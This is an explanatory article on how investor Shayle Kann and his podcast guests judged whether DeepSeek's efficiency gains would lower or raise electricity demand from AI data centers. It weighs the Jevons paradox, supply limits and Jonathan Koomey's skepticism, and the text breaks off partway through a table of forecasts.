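# Shayle Kann on AI efficiency, DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox in electricity demand

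## Shayle Kann and the DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Shayle Kann is a climate-technology investor at Energy Impact Partners, a New York firm, and the host of *Catalyst*, a podcast about decarbonization. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with AI models apparently built with far less computation than American companies were using, and Kann began asking on the show how that would affect electricity demand. More efficient AI might need fewer power plants, or it might become so cheap and widely used that utilities need just as many plants or more. Power companies and their customers have money at stake, because plants and transmission lines take years to build and someone has to pay for them even if the expected data centers never arrive.

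At Energy Impact Partners, Kann leads the Frontier strategy, which backs new technologies for deep decarbonization. The firm's team page, *a deep bench with a track record of delivering results*, lists Form Energy, a maker of long-duration batteries, and Sublime Systems, a maker of low-carbon cement, among his investments. Before that, he built and ran GTM Research, a market-research business, and worked on policy at California's utility regulator.

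Many of the firm's backers have a direct stake in how much electricity Americans use. Energy Impact Partners' 2015 launch announcement, *New Strategic Investment Firm to Focus on Innovation in Energy Efficiency*, named the utilities Southern Company, National Grid and Xcel Energy as the first investors. Duke Energy and Microsoft's Climate Innovation Fund invested in the second fund, according to ImpactAlpha's *Energy Impact Partners raises more than $1 billion for its second fund*. Southern was still an investor when the firm closed its latest flagship fund, which has more than 75 backers (Energy Impact Partners, 2025). Kann's firm therefore has a mixed interest in load growth, because a utility generally profits from new data centers, while Microsoft has to buy the power for them.

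### Load, energy and an identity

Load is the electric power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, and load growth is its increase over time. Load can be measured in gigawatts, and drawing one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. Virginia's data centers used just under 34,000 gigawatt-hours in 2023, almost 26% of the state's electricity, which is an average load of nearly four gigawatts.

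AI companies use electricity in two ways. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation the finished model performs each time someone uses it. Both run mostly on specialized chips called GPUs, and engineers often count training effort in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. For either activity the following holds by definition:

*electricity use = amount of service × electricity per unit of service*

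The "service" might be models trained or questions answered. The second term depends on how much calculation each unit of service takes and how much electricity each calculation uses. Better algorithms reduce the calculation needed (algorithmic efficiency), and better chips reduce the electricity used per calculation (hardware efficiency). DeepSeek's gains were mostly algorithmic.

If electricity per unit of service falls to a tenth and people use the same amount of AI as before, total electricity use also falls to a tenth. If they use ten times as much AI, total electricity use doesn't change. Economists call it a rebound effect when lower cost prompts extra use that cancels part of the saving. When the rebound is so large that total use rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would make England burn more coal.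 An efficiency figure alone is therefore not enough to predict whether total use will rise or fall.

### Monday 27 January 2025

Kann recorded the episode on the Monday of the crash and released it that Thursday. It was the second half of a conversation with Nat Bullard, a co-founder of the data company Halcyon, about Bullard's annual slide deck on energy and climate. Latitude Media, which produces *Catalyst*, published the transcript.

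They had discussed load growth in general before Kann turned to DeepSeek. Bullard had copied two decades of official American forecasts from old PDFs by hand. Twenty years earlier, forecasters expected load to grow by 1.5% to 2% a year over the following decade. By 2020 they expected about 0.5%, and the figure had since risen above 1%. Kann rounded it up to 1.5% and pointed out that the country had managed faster growth in the early 2000s. He said the industry was struggling because it had got used to stagnation, though he acknowledged that growth might turn out to be 3%.

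DeepSeek released a general model, V3, in late December. On 20 January it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. A week later, investors sold chip stocks. *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks, AI startups* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% and lost roughly $600 billion in market value. Broadcom, another chipmaker, fell more than 19% that day (Fortune, 2025).

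Some power companies did worse. Vistra fell more than 28%, Talen Energy 21.6% and Constellation Energy nearly 21%, according to Allison Good (2025) of S&P Global, and NuScale and Oklo, which develop small nuclear reactors, each lost over a quarter of their value. Kann told listeners that the power companies benefiting from expected load growth had "all crashed", which was true of the independent producers that sell electricity at market prices. Regulated utilities held up much better. Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* shows that Southern, Duke and American Electric Power, two of which back Kann's firm, ended the day higher.

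The companies that fell hardest had also risen the most. Vistra and Constellation were the second- and tenth-best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024, and Utility Dive noted that even after the crash, Vistra and Talen traded at more than twice their price of a year earlier. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore wrote that the promise of data-center load had "effectively been washed out" of the share prices. The crash indicates how much investors had been paying for expected load, but it is weak evidence about the load itself, since most of Monday's sellers had known about DeepSeek for a few days at most.

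### Bullard's training comparison

Bullard had prepared his DeepSeek slide weeks before the crash. He compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Llama has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and took just under 31 million GPU-hours to train. V3 has 671 billion parameters and took fewer than 2.8 million, with similar results. He reasoned that because GPUs use electricity, the comparison can serve "as a lens on efficiency".

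The figures are right. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours, and Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million. The ratio is about 11, which Kann rounded to 10. The developers' published test scores also support "similar results". On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, V3 scored 75.9 and Llama 73.3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1 and Llama 51.1. Llama's scores come from Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

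| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Chip | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H100 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |

V3 is bigger than Llama only in total parameters, so its shorter training time is less surprising than Bullard's description of a bigger model trained in fewer hours suggests. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 5.5% of its parameters are active at a given moment. Llama is a "dense" model and uses all of its parameters for every token, which is 11 times as many as V3 uses.

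A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. For Llama that gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's published figure. For V3 it gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, 11 to 12 times less. Sparse activation therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours.

The difference in chips complicates this comparison, but less than one might expect. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), an academic paper that makes the same comparison, calls the H100 superior. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that the two chips have the same computing power but the H800 has less bandwidth for communicating with other chips. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with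 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed in that format as twice its speed in the 16-bit format that Meta used. The amount of work done in a GPU-hour can therefore vary, but here the differences roughly cancel, since dividing the operations by the hours gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip for both runs.

Meta rates its H100s at 700 watts each. At that power, the chips in the Llama run used at most about 22 gigawatt-hours, and those in the V3 run about two if they drew the same power. These figures exclude cooling and the rest of the servers. A one-gigawatt data center uses 22 gigawatt-hours in less than a day, so the saving on a single final training run is tiny compared with the load that utilities were planning for. It matters for the grid only if the same gain extends to everything else AI companies do with their chips, including experiments, further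 training runs and inference.

Llama may also not have been the right comparison. Meta's engineers wrote that they had chosen a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, so part of the elevenfold gap reflects Meta's caution rather than anything new DeepSeek had learned. Patel and colleagues add that, on common estimates, the computation needed for a given level of capability had already been falling about fourfold a year. On that view, DeepSeek was ahead of a trend that forecasters of data-center load should already have been counting on. I find no sign in the episode that either man saw it that way.

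Bullard misdescribed the cost when he said that a Chinese hedge fund had "funded" V3 with $5.5 million. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" gives a figure of $5.576 million, calculated by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers one training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show what it takes to build a company able to do that run. The hedge fund, High-Flyer, did pay for DeepSeek, but Patel and colleagues were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its lifetime.

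### Where the thirtyfold figure comes from

Kann also said that, as he understood it, DeepSeek was about 30 times more efficient in inference. He gave no source, but the figure was already circulating. On 23 January Elizabeth Gibney had written in *Nature* that DeepSeek was charging users of R1 around one-thirtieth of what OpenAI's comparable model, o1, cost to run, and New Atlas and others repeated this. List prices support Gibney's figure. DeepSeek (2025) charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, or 27 times as much.

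This price ratio is almost certainly the source of Kann's figure of 30. It compares R1 with o1, whereas Bullard's training figure compared V3 with Llama. Latitude Media's *Does DeepSeek call the data center boom into question*, from the same days, quoted different ratios from the analyst Azeem Azhar, who put R1 at about a tenth of o1's cost and V3 at a fifth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The price of a model's output can change while the energy needed to produce it stays the same. TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025) reported that DeepSeek launched V3 at a promotional rate of 2 yuan per million output tokens and raised it to 8 yuan on 9 February. Estimating energy from price would have wrongly suggested that V3's energy use per token quadrupled overnight. Profit margins also differ between companies. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek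 was selling R1's output at cost to win customers, which OpenAI had less reason to do.

DeepSeek had made real savings in inference. The same analysts say a technique called multi-head latent attention lets a model keep track of a conversation with about 93% less memory, so each chip can serve more users. But no one had shown that these savings cut electricity use thirtyfold. Scott Chamberlin of Neuralwatt, who ran an early test, concluded that DeepSeek used about as much energy per token as commonly used models and that its longer answers could raise its total energy use. Kann's tenfold figure rests on published counts of chip time, but his thirtyfold figure should carry little weight in any estimate of electricity demand.

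### A tenth of the gigawatts, or none saved

Kann asked listeners to assume that DeepSeek's methods would become standard, then described two possible outcomes. In the first, the industry needs only "a 10th or 30th the gigawatts we thought we needed", which he presented as the stock market's view at the time of recording. In the second, which he called the Jevons paradox version, training and running models becomes so cheap that people do 10, 30 or 100 times more of both, and electricity demand ends up unchanged or higher.

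In terms of the identity, the first outcome holds the amount of service at what planners had expected, while the second lets it grow at least as fast as efficiency improves. Bullard expected the answer to "land somewhere in between", but that range is wide. If efficiency improves tenfold and use triples, load comes to 30% of the plan, which would still be a disaster for anyone who had built for all of it.

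The first outcome would also have a proportionally smaller effect on the grid as a whole, because AI accounts for only part of the forecast growth in demand. The investment bank Jefferies, whose analysts said DeepSeek called the demand projections into question, estimated that AI made up about 75% of forecast American demand growth through 2030–35. Even if growth from AI were only a tenth of the forecast, roughly a third of the total forecast growth would remain.

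John Quigley, a former environment secretary of Pennsylvania, argued most forcefully for the first outcome in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek*. He wrote that DeepSeek had "demolished" the case for rapidly building gas plants, since its model needed perhaps as little as 2% of the usual chips and energy. V3's training figures support a share closer to 9%. Quigley also conceded that cheaper AI would probably raise power needs in the long run. He objected to rushing into gas in the short and medium run, which is compatible with accepting the Jevons argument over a longer period.

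Bullard described the risk of such a rush for Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, a small Virginia utility with a peak load of 1.2 gigawatts. It had received requests to connect single sites up to four times that size. If the cooperative built for them and the projects got "deep sunk", as he put it, its existing customers could have to pay for what it had built.

On the other side, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would skyrocket as it became more efficient and accessible, according to Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*. The post is strictly about how much AI people will use, and electricity demand can still fall if efficiency improves faster than use grows. Others went further that week. The economist Nouriel Roubini expected a massive increase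 in demand for computation, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*, and Morgan Stanley's energy analysts saw "multiple indications" that the paradox applied to that demand. Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the idea but found it closer to reality than talk of a glut. As evidence, they said demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A few days of chip prices can't show much about electricity demand in 2030, though they pointed the opposite way from Monday's share prices.

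Many specialists did not commit to either view. Evercore's analysts declared the data-center premium gone but added in the same note that faster adoption could still support higher power demand. Himali Parmar of the consultancy ICF told Utility Dive that it was too early to tell whether the forecasts had allowed enough for efficiency.

Kann did not say which outcome he expected either. Bullard brought up Nadella, saying he had never imagined a Microsoft chief executive citing the Jevons paradox. "Well, he's got a certain interest in it, yes," Kann replied. Microsoft had committed to spending $80 billion on data centers, an investment that looks better if demand for AI is nearly unlimited. Kann then turned to whether developers would still need gigawatt-scale sites.

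## How efficiency gains can leave electricity demand unchanged or higher

In the months after the crash, Kann came to doubt that more efficient AI would lower electricity demand. His episodes contain two reasons, often without distinguishing them. The Jevons argument is that efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use far more of it. The supply-limit argument is that AI companies already want more electricity than anyone can deliver, so they will use whatever efficiency frees up. Either could be true without the other, because the first depends on how strongly buyers respond to price and the second on how far demand exceeds what the industry can build.

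### The condition behind the Jevons paradox

In his 1865 book *The Coal Question*, Jevons called it "a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it (Kent Clark Center, *Coal, AI & Jevons*, 2025). Watt's steam engine and its successors had made coal attractive for more and more purposes, and these new uses consumed more coal than the engines saved.

This happens only if the price of the service falls and demand is highly elastic. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in use that follows a one percent fall in price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g, the whole price of AI falls by the same factor, and the elasticity e is constant. Use then rises by a factor of g^e while electricity per unit of use falls by a factor of g, so:

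*change in electricity use = g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)*

For a tenfold efficiency gain, this gives:

| Elasticity (e) | Use of AI | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

If AI becomes ten times as efficient and the elasticity is 0.5, AI use more than triples, but electricity use still falls by two-thirds. In January, Kann spoke of people doing 10, 30 or 100 times more with AI. With the same tenfold efficiency gain, those increases correspond to elasticities of 1, about 1.5 and 2, respectively.

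Under the same assumptions, total spending on AI also changes by a factor of g^(e−1), because the price falls by a factor of g while use rises by a factor of g^e. So electricity use rises only if customers spend more on AI in total than they did before the price fell. The Kent Clark Center thought it "at best, questionable" that demand would grow that much, but it didn't estimate the elasticity. A constant elasticity is also a simplification, because the first price cuts might open up many new uses and later ones very few.

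### How much of the price falls

The formula also assumes that the whole price of AI falls in line with efficiency gains. That was a fair approximation for steam power, where fuel was a large part of the cost, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. According to Latitude Media's transcript of the January episode, Bullard cited figures from the research organization Epoch AI that he got from Andy Lubershane, the head of research at Kann's firm. Electricity made up 1.7% to 6.3% of the cost of developing a model, including experiments, while research staff, including their equity, made up 30% to almost 50%. Bullard added that electricity's share was probably higher for inference. In Latitude Media's March 2026 episode *AI scaling pathways*, Jake Elder, another of Kann's colleagues, put energy at 5% to 15% of the total cost of an AI data center.

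An improvement might save only electricity, as when a new chip has the same price and speed as the old one but draws a tenth of the power. If electricity is 5% of the cost, the total price falls by only 4.5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises by about 7%, and electricity use falls to 0.11 times its original level. The elasticity would have to be about 50 for electricity use to stay the same. Even at the top of Elder's range for electricity's share of the cost, it would have to be about 16, which is far higher than economists find for ordinary goods, so the Jevons paradox is practically ruled out for this kind of efficiency gain.

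Algorithmic gains are different because they also reduce the need for chips and buildings. Sheldon Kimber, chief executive of the renewable-energy developer Intersect Power, gave Kann a rough budget for a one-gigawatt data center with its own power supply: $30 billion for chips, $10 billion for the building and its equipment, and $5–6 billion for power plants and batteries. An algorithm that needs a tenth as much computation reduces all three costs. The price of running a model could then fall almost in proportion, and the simple formula would be roughly right.

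It's less accurate for developing models, because better algorithms don't make researchers cheaper. If staff are 40% of the cost and everything else becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to 46% of what it was. With an elasticity of 1.5, companies would develop about 3.2 times as much and use about a third as much electricity as before. Electricity use would fall unless the elasticity were at least about 3. But a company racing to build the best model may not base its decisions on price. It may run its chips for just as long to train a better model, in which case its electricity use doesn't change.

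Most new chips fall somewhere between these cases. Kann had discussed chip efficiency in 2024 with Christian Belady, a former Microsoft vice president, in the Latitude Media episode *Can chip efficiency slow AI's energy demand?* Nvidia had just announced an AI chip with 25 times the energy efficiency of its predecessor, and Google had announced one with a 67% improvement. The episode was about whether such chips would lead to energy savings or "just more powerful computing". That depends partly on whether a new chip also makes each calculation cheaper, as new chips usually have. Nvidia's chips have also tended to draw more power as they became more efficient. The company rates the A100 at 400 watts and its successor, the H100, at 700. In an account of a panel on AI hardware, the National Academies said today's AI chips are more than 1,000 times as efficient as their predecessors and noted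 that some experts expect further gains to create more demand. The history fits that view, but AI also became far more capable over the same period, so people would have used more of it even at a constant price.

### The watt-bit spread

Electricity is such a small part of the cost that AI companies can afford to pay much more for it than they do. Brian Janous, a former vice president of energy at Microsoft who co-founded the data-center developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure, calls this gap the "watt-bit spread". He adapted the term from the "spark spread", the difference between the value of electricity and the cost of the gas burned to make it. He discussed the idea with Kann in December 2024. Kann reran the conversation the following August as Latitude Media's *Explaining the ‘Watt-Bit Spread’* (2025) and said he still thought the idea was the best way to explain the economics.

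Figures from DeepSeek's training run illustrate the gap. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and draws 700 watts brings in about $2.86 per kilowatt-hour, while American industrial customers pay less than ten cents per kilowatt-hour on average. Most of the $2.86 has to cover the chip, the building and the staff. But once a company has bought the chip, switching it off to save electricity loses nearly all of that income. *Bits-to-Watts*, an energy-economics paper, uses similar reasoning to estimate the short-run willingness to pay for electricity from the prices of more than 75 cloud-computing services.

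Janous put the full cost of a data center, including chips, at about $25 billion per gigawatt. He argued that if a utility asks for $1 billion of that to build the grid connection, the sum is small beside the $24 billion that will follow. Kimber's figures are higher but lead to the same conclusion. Bullard quoted Lubershane to Kann as saying that "energy is everything and energy is nothing," meaning that a company can't run its chips without power, but the price of that power hardly matters.

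Because electricity is a small share of the cost of AI, improvements that save only electricity barely change the price of AI, so they are very unlikely to cause the Jevons paradox. But the small share also means that a company short of power will use every megawatt it can get. If such a company has a one-gigawatt connection and its chips become ten times as efficient, it will probably do ten times as much calculation rather than hand back 900 megawatts, provided it has the customers. This can happen without a fall in the price of AI, because efficiency lets the company do work that it previously had to turn away for lack of power.

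Kann asked Janous whether the spread might be artificially high because of where the industry was in its cycle. Janous conceded that it might be, but he believed, as Latitude Media's *Needing both power and revenue, data center construction faces hesitation* also reports, that demand for compute would exceed the available power through 2030. Kann replied that this timeline would worry him if he were building the infrastructure. Power plants and transmission lines last 20 to 40 years, but a company might have only two or three years left to charge shortage prices after building them. Janous proposed that utilities charge data centers extra for early delivery. He didn't expect the load to disappear afterwards, since data centers "don't really get turned off".

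### When supply sets the load

Kann made the supply-limit argument most clearly in March 2025, in a conversation with Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher skeptical of forecasts of rapid load growth. In Latitude Media's transcript, Kann first described what he took to be other people's view. Before DeepSeek, he said, people had come to think that the grid would limit AI's load growth before demand did. DeepSeek briefly weakened that belief, and then the Jevons paradox restored it. Kann asked Koomey whether he agreed that this was the general view.

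Later in the conversation, Kann gave his own view that demand doesn't have to be infinite, because shortages of transformers, labor, power or chips will stop companies from building as much as they want. He had come to believe that "demand is not going to be the limiting factor", at least in the near term. But he was "setting aside dramatic energy efficiency improvements", and he said he had no idea how large those could be. His argument therefore doesn't settle what happens after a gain like DeepSeek's, which depends on how large the gain is relative to the shortage.

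Suppose that over the next few years the industry can build enough to supply 20 gigawatts of new AI load, while AI companies want 80 gigawatts at today's efficiency. Load then grows by 20 gigawatts. If efficiency triples, the companies need about 27 gigawatts for everything they had planned, which is still more than 20, so load grows by as much as before. If efficiency improves tenfold, they need only 8 gigawatts, and load grows by 12 gigawatts less unless they find more to do. In general, an efficiency gain reduces load growth only if it is larger than the ratio of what companies want to what the industry can build, which is four in this example.

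The two arguments are stronger together. After the tenfold gain, use has to grow to 2.5 times the original plans to use all 20 gigawatts. If the price of AI also falls tenfold, an elasticity of about 0.4 is enough, whereas the Jevons argument on its own requires an elasticity of 1 to keep load from falling. Someone who doubts that demand for AI is elastic enough for a true Jevons paradox could still reasonably expect load not to fall.

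However, a supply limit can only keep load where it would have been without the efficiency gain, not push it higher, and the limit is temporary. If the industry can build for another 20 gigawatts in each later period, a backlog of 80 gigawatts takes four periods to clear, but one of 27 takes less than a period and a half. The threefold gain therefore makes no difference to load at first but can reduce it later. Kann was right to confine his claim to the near term, but utilities deciding whether to build plants that last for decades need to know what happens after that.

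It's also hard to know how much power companies' projects really need. In the conversation with Janous, Kann used American Electric Power as an example of a utility with 80 gigawatts of requests, not all of which could be real. Janous said some developers were "just two guys with a truck" who had paid $10,000 for a place in the queue. If only a quarter of the 80 gigawatts were real, there would be no backlog, and any efficiency gain would immediately start to lower load unless use grew.

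Kann lists shortages of both power and chips. When power is scarce, a company can use any efficiency gain to do more with the same electricity. When chips are scarce, better algorithms don't change the load, because every chip keeps running. Chips that draw less power do reduce it, because the company has no spare chips to use the electricity it saves. If the industry can get only ten million chips, replacing chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, with equally fast ones that need one kilowatt lowers the load from 15 gigawatts to 10.

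By 2026 Kann and his guests were describing shortages of both. Lubershane said in Latitude Media's *Enter the electric supercycle* that gas turbines took about five years to arrive and most other grid equipment at least three, at two to three times the prices of five years earlier. Elder thought that if the industry tried to build a couple of hundred gigawatts a year, it would probably run short of chips before it ran out of places to put them. Kann also gave more weight to local opposition to data centers, which could block a project even where power was available. In Latitude Media's *What comes after the data center backlash*, Janous expected the shortage to last until 2030 and possibly into the early 2030s. His company, Cloverleaf, develops data center sites and so benefits from scarcity, but the equipment delays support his forecast.

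### From "unlikely" to a Jevons verdict

Kann's judgment of DeepSeek changed over 2025. About three weeks after the crash, he asked Kimber whether DeepSeek had affected demand for large data centers or the market had overreacted. Kimber gave three reasons to dismiss it, according to Latitude Media's transcript. He stressed that he wasn't an AI engineer. He was also raising about $9 billion for energy projects and hoped to sell much of their power to data centers.

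Kimber first objected that DeepSeek had made a "distilled" model. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so someone must first use the energy to train the larger one. DeepSeek did release small distilled versions of R1, but V3's low training cost came mostly from sparse activation. Distillation can also save a lot of energy overall, since a company trains the large model once and may run the small one billions of times. Kimber also suspected, without offering evidence, that China had exaggerated because it wanted to show off a powerful model without admitting that American chip controls had failed.

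He then said that if the efficiency was real, "every megawatt hour of power can produce more intelligence", and he saw no reason to use less power. Whether that follows depends on the same elasticity as before. Suppose companies keep using the same amount of electricity after a tenfold gain and produce ten times as much AI. With an elasticity of 1.5, they have to cut the price by a factor of about 4.6 to sell it all, but they earn more than twice as much per megawatt-hour, so they will want more electricity. With an elasticity of 0.5, they have to cut the price a hundredfold and earn a tenth as much per megawatt-hour. Kimber was confident that putting more power into an efficient model would make it smarter, which is a reason to expect high elasticity, but he didn't estimate how much customers would pay for the improvement.

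Kann replied that the common view had quickly returned to the Jevons paradox. He raised the counterargument that efficiency had kept data-center load fairly flat before the AI boom, but he doubted that the first big jump in AI efficiency should immediately lower the forecast for load growth. He said that would mean "we had already found the ceiling" and that the ceiling was now lower.

This condition for lowering a forecast is too strict. Electricity demand can fall even when AI use is far below its ceiling, as it does in the table when use triples after a tenfold efficiency gain. Kann's conclusion is easier to defend with the supply-limit argument. If forecasters already assumed that construction limits would keep load below what companies wanted, a moderate efficiency gain would give them no reason to change their near-term numbers.

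In October 2025 Kann discussed DeepSeek again, this time with Lubershane. Lubershane said that demand for AI might disappoint or, separately, that AI might become so efficient that people could use the same amount with 10 or 100 times less energy. He pointed out that algorithms had been improving for a decade and said the question was whether the pace would change dramatically. Kann answered that DeepSeek had ultimately been an example of the Jevons paradox. People would just do more, he said in Latitude Media's transcript, and "maybe there's some limit to that, but I dunno where it is".

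Here Kann was speaking for himself, whereas in March he had attributed the Jevons argument to others. His evidence was that expectations of load growth had recovered almost immediately. That shows DeepSeek didn't stop the building boom, but not that cheaper AI kept it going. Companies would have kept building anyway if they had a large enough backlog or expected better models to bring in new customers. Kann said in the same conversation that investment had so much momentum that it would take a while to stop. To call DeepSeek a Jevons case, one would need to know how much of the later growth in AI use came from lower prices.

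Lubershane thought the grid could add tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade but not hundreds, while estimates of future demand differed by a factor of ten. Kann asked whether the balance between supply and demand would have shifted meaningfully back by 2030, and both men bet that it wouldn't. If they are right, efficiency gains may do little to lower load before 2030, even if Kann is wrong about the Jevons paradox.

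## Jonathan Koomey's objection and the evidence since

Jonathan Koomey, the skeptic Kann interviewed in March 2025, has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, first at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, then at Stanford and now at his own firm. He agreed that data centers were growing quickly but rejected the idea that their load would keep rising for the foreseeable future as fast as the grid allowed, partly because he had seen an earlier version of that forecast fail.

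### The record from 2000 to 2018

Around 2000, widely quoted forecasters claimed that computers already used 13% of American electricity and that the internet would need half of it within ten years. Koomey's group added up the equipment and got 3%. In Latitude Media's transcript, he then says that data-center electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, which alarmed the industry into working on efficiency. From 2010 to 2018, he says, computing output rose about sixfold while electricity use rose only 6%.

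Koomey didn't say whether these figures were American or global. He and Eric Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that the doubling occurred both in the US and worldwide. The 6% is global and comes from a 2020 *Science* article by Masanet, Koomey and others, "Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates". The American record is less reassuring. Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 report to Congress, which Koomey also worked on, estimated that US data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016 (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours), 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Their use was therefore already growing before the chatbot boom, and an American utility can't assume the 6% describes its own past.

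The global record is still good evidence against the Jevons paradox in ordinary computing. If output rose sixfold and electricity use rose 6%, electricity per unit of computing fell by a factor of about 5.7. If prices fell by the same factor and cheaper computing caused all the growth in use, the price elasticity would be about 1.03, barely above the threshold for the paradox. But smartphones and streaming video must have caused some of that growth, so the true elasticity was probably below 1, and efficiency probably saved electricity.

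Kann had raised this history himself in his February conversation with Kimber. He and Koomey disagreed about whether it would repeat.

### Koomey's case and Kann's replies

Koomey said that rebounds are usually small. When cars become more efficient, people drive a little more, which cancels perhaps 10% to 20% of the saving. With a 15% rebound, a tenfold gain in AI efficiency would still cut electricity use by about three-quarters.

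Cars are a poor comparison, though, because better algorithms can lower the price of AI much more than better engines lower the cost of driving. Koomey thought it was a mistake to tie the argument to efficiency. As he saw it, AI companies were really claiming that demand for their product was infinite, and he wanted people to examine that claim directly.

Koomey had several doubts about it. Companies are liable for what their software tells customers, and he wasn't sure anyone could fix the errors of a technology that had told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. OpenAI was losing a lot of money and had no obvious route to profit. Tenfold increases in computation had typically improved accuracy by 10% to 30%, and the next one would be much harder to build. Kann thought the errors were becoming less common, but shared the concern about revenue and said the market was taking "a bit of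 a leap of faith".

Koomey also expected scarcity to make the industry more efficient, as it had after 2005. He said better chip architectures, software, algorithms and special-purpose computers could together bring improvements of "orders of magnitude". He recalled that the supercomputing staff at Lawrence Berkeley once asked for a machine that would draw 40 megawatts. The director, Steven Chu, told them the lab didn't have the power, and they came back with a design that needed 16 or 18.

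Kann replied that one of the main savings after 2005 came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms and into hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that companies such as Google and Microsoft run. Work that has already moved can't produce that saving again. Engineers measure part of the saving with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Moving the same computers from a server room with a PUE of 2 to a hyperscale site with a PUE of 1.1 would cut total power by 45%. After that, even perfect cooling and power delivery could cut the remaining power by only 9%.

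This is a good reply, but it covers only part of the earlier saving. Hyperscale operators also keep their machines busier, and the machines have improved. Koomey and Masanet say that computing efficiency at peak output has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. That's slower than before, but still roughly an eightfold gain over eight years.

Kann also replied with his supply-limit argument. Koomey said this effectively assumed infinite demand, since companies would still build as much as they could. But unlike infinite demand, a finite backlog eventually clears, so the supply-limit argument can hold only for a limited time.

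### Kann's two forecasts and Koomey's doubling

Toward the end of the episode, Kann said that about a year earlier he had bet a friend that US data-center capacity would more than double by 2030. Koomey pointed out that capacity had probably doubled between 2021 and 2024, so the base year mattered. Kann then restated the question with March 2025 as the baseline, which made it harder for him to win.

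Kann was also unsure of the starting figure. He first said about 20 gigawatts, then 25, and Koomey thought the true number was higher. In January 2026, Kann told Bullard in another Latitude Media episode that the country had about 30 gigawatts two years earlier, roughly when he made the bet. Depending on the baseline, he needs from 40 to more than 60 gigawatts to win the bet.

Koomey said another doubling wouldn't surprise him, "but I would say probably that's about it". He reasoned that if data centers went from 5% of American electricity to 10% in five years, they would add about one percentage point a year to national demand growth. Vehicles, heating and industry might add another one or two points. He considered that manageable. He also warned that anyone claiming to know how much electricity data centers would use in 2035 was making it up.

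In October 2025, Kann made a second forecast, guessing that power would still be scarce in 2030. That forecast could prove right and his first one wrong, since a severe enough shortage would prevent capacity from doubling.

### Data-center load since 2023

Even past load is uncertain, because companies keep much of the data private. Koomey told Kann that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published two estimates for 2022 within a year, and that the first was 50% higher than the second.

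With that caveat, data centers' electricity use has grown fast worldwide. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. Use at AI-focused data centers rose 50%.

For the United States, the best recent evidence is indirect. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that national electricity demand grew 2.8% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, and that data centers contributed around half of the 2025 increase. Data centers therefore added about one percentage point to demand growth that year, as in Koomey's arithmetic. That increase is large for the data-center industry but modest for the country, so both Kann and Koomey could cite it.

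It also suggests that some current estimates are out of date. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, put data centers at roughly 4.5% of American electricity "now", but Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for 2023 was already 4.4%. EPRI (2026), a slide deck from the utility-backed Electric Power Research Institute, estimates the share at 4% to 5% for 2024. Adding a percentage point to the middle of that range gives about 5.4% for 2025.

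The main forecasts have risen since the debate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) and EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) both give wide ranges:

| Source | Area | Recent use | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh, about 3% of all electricity |
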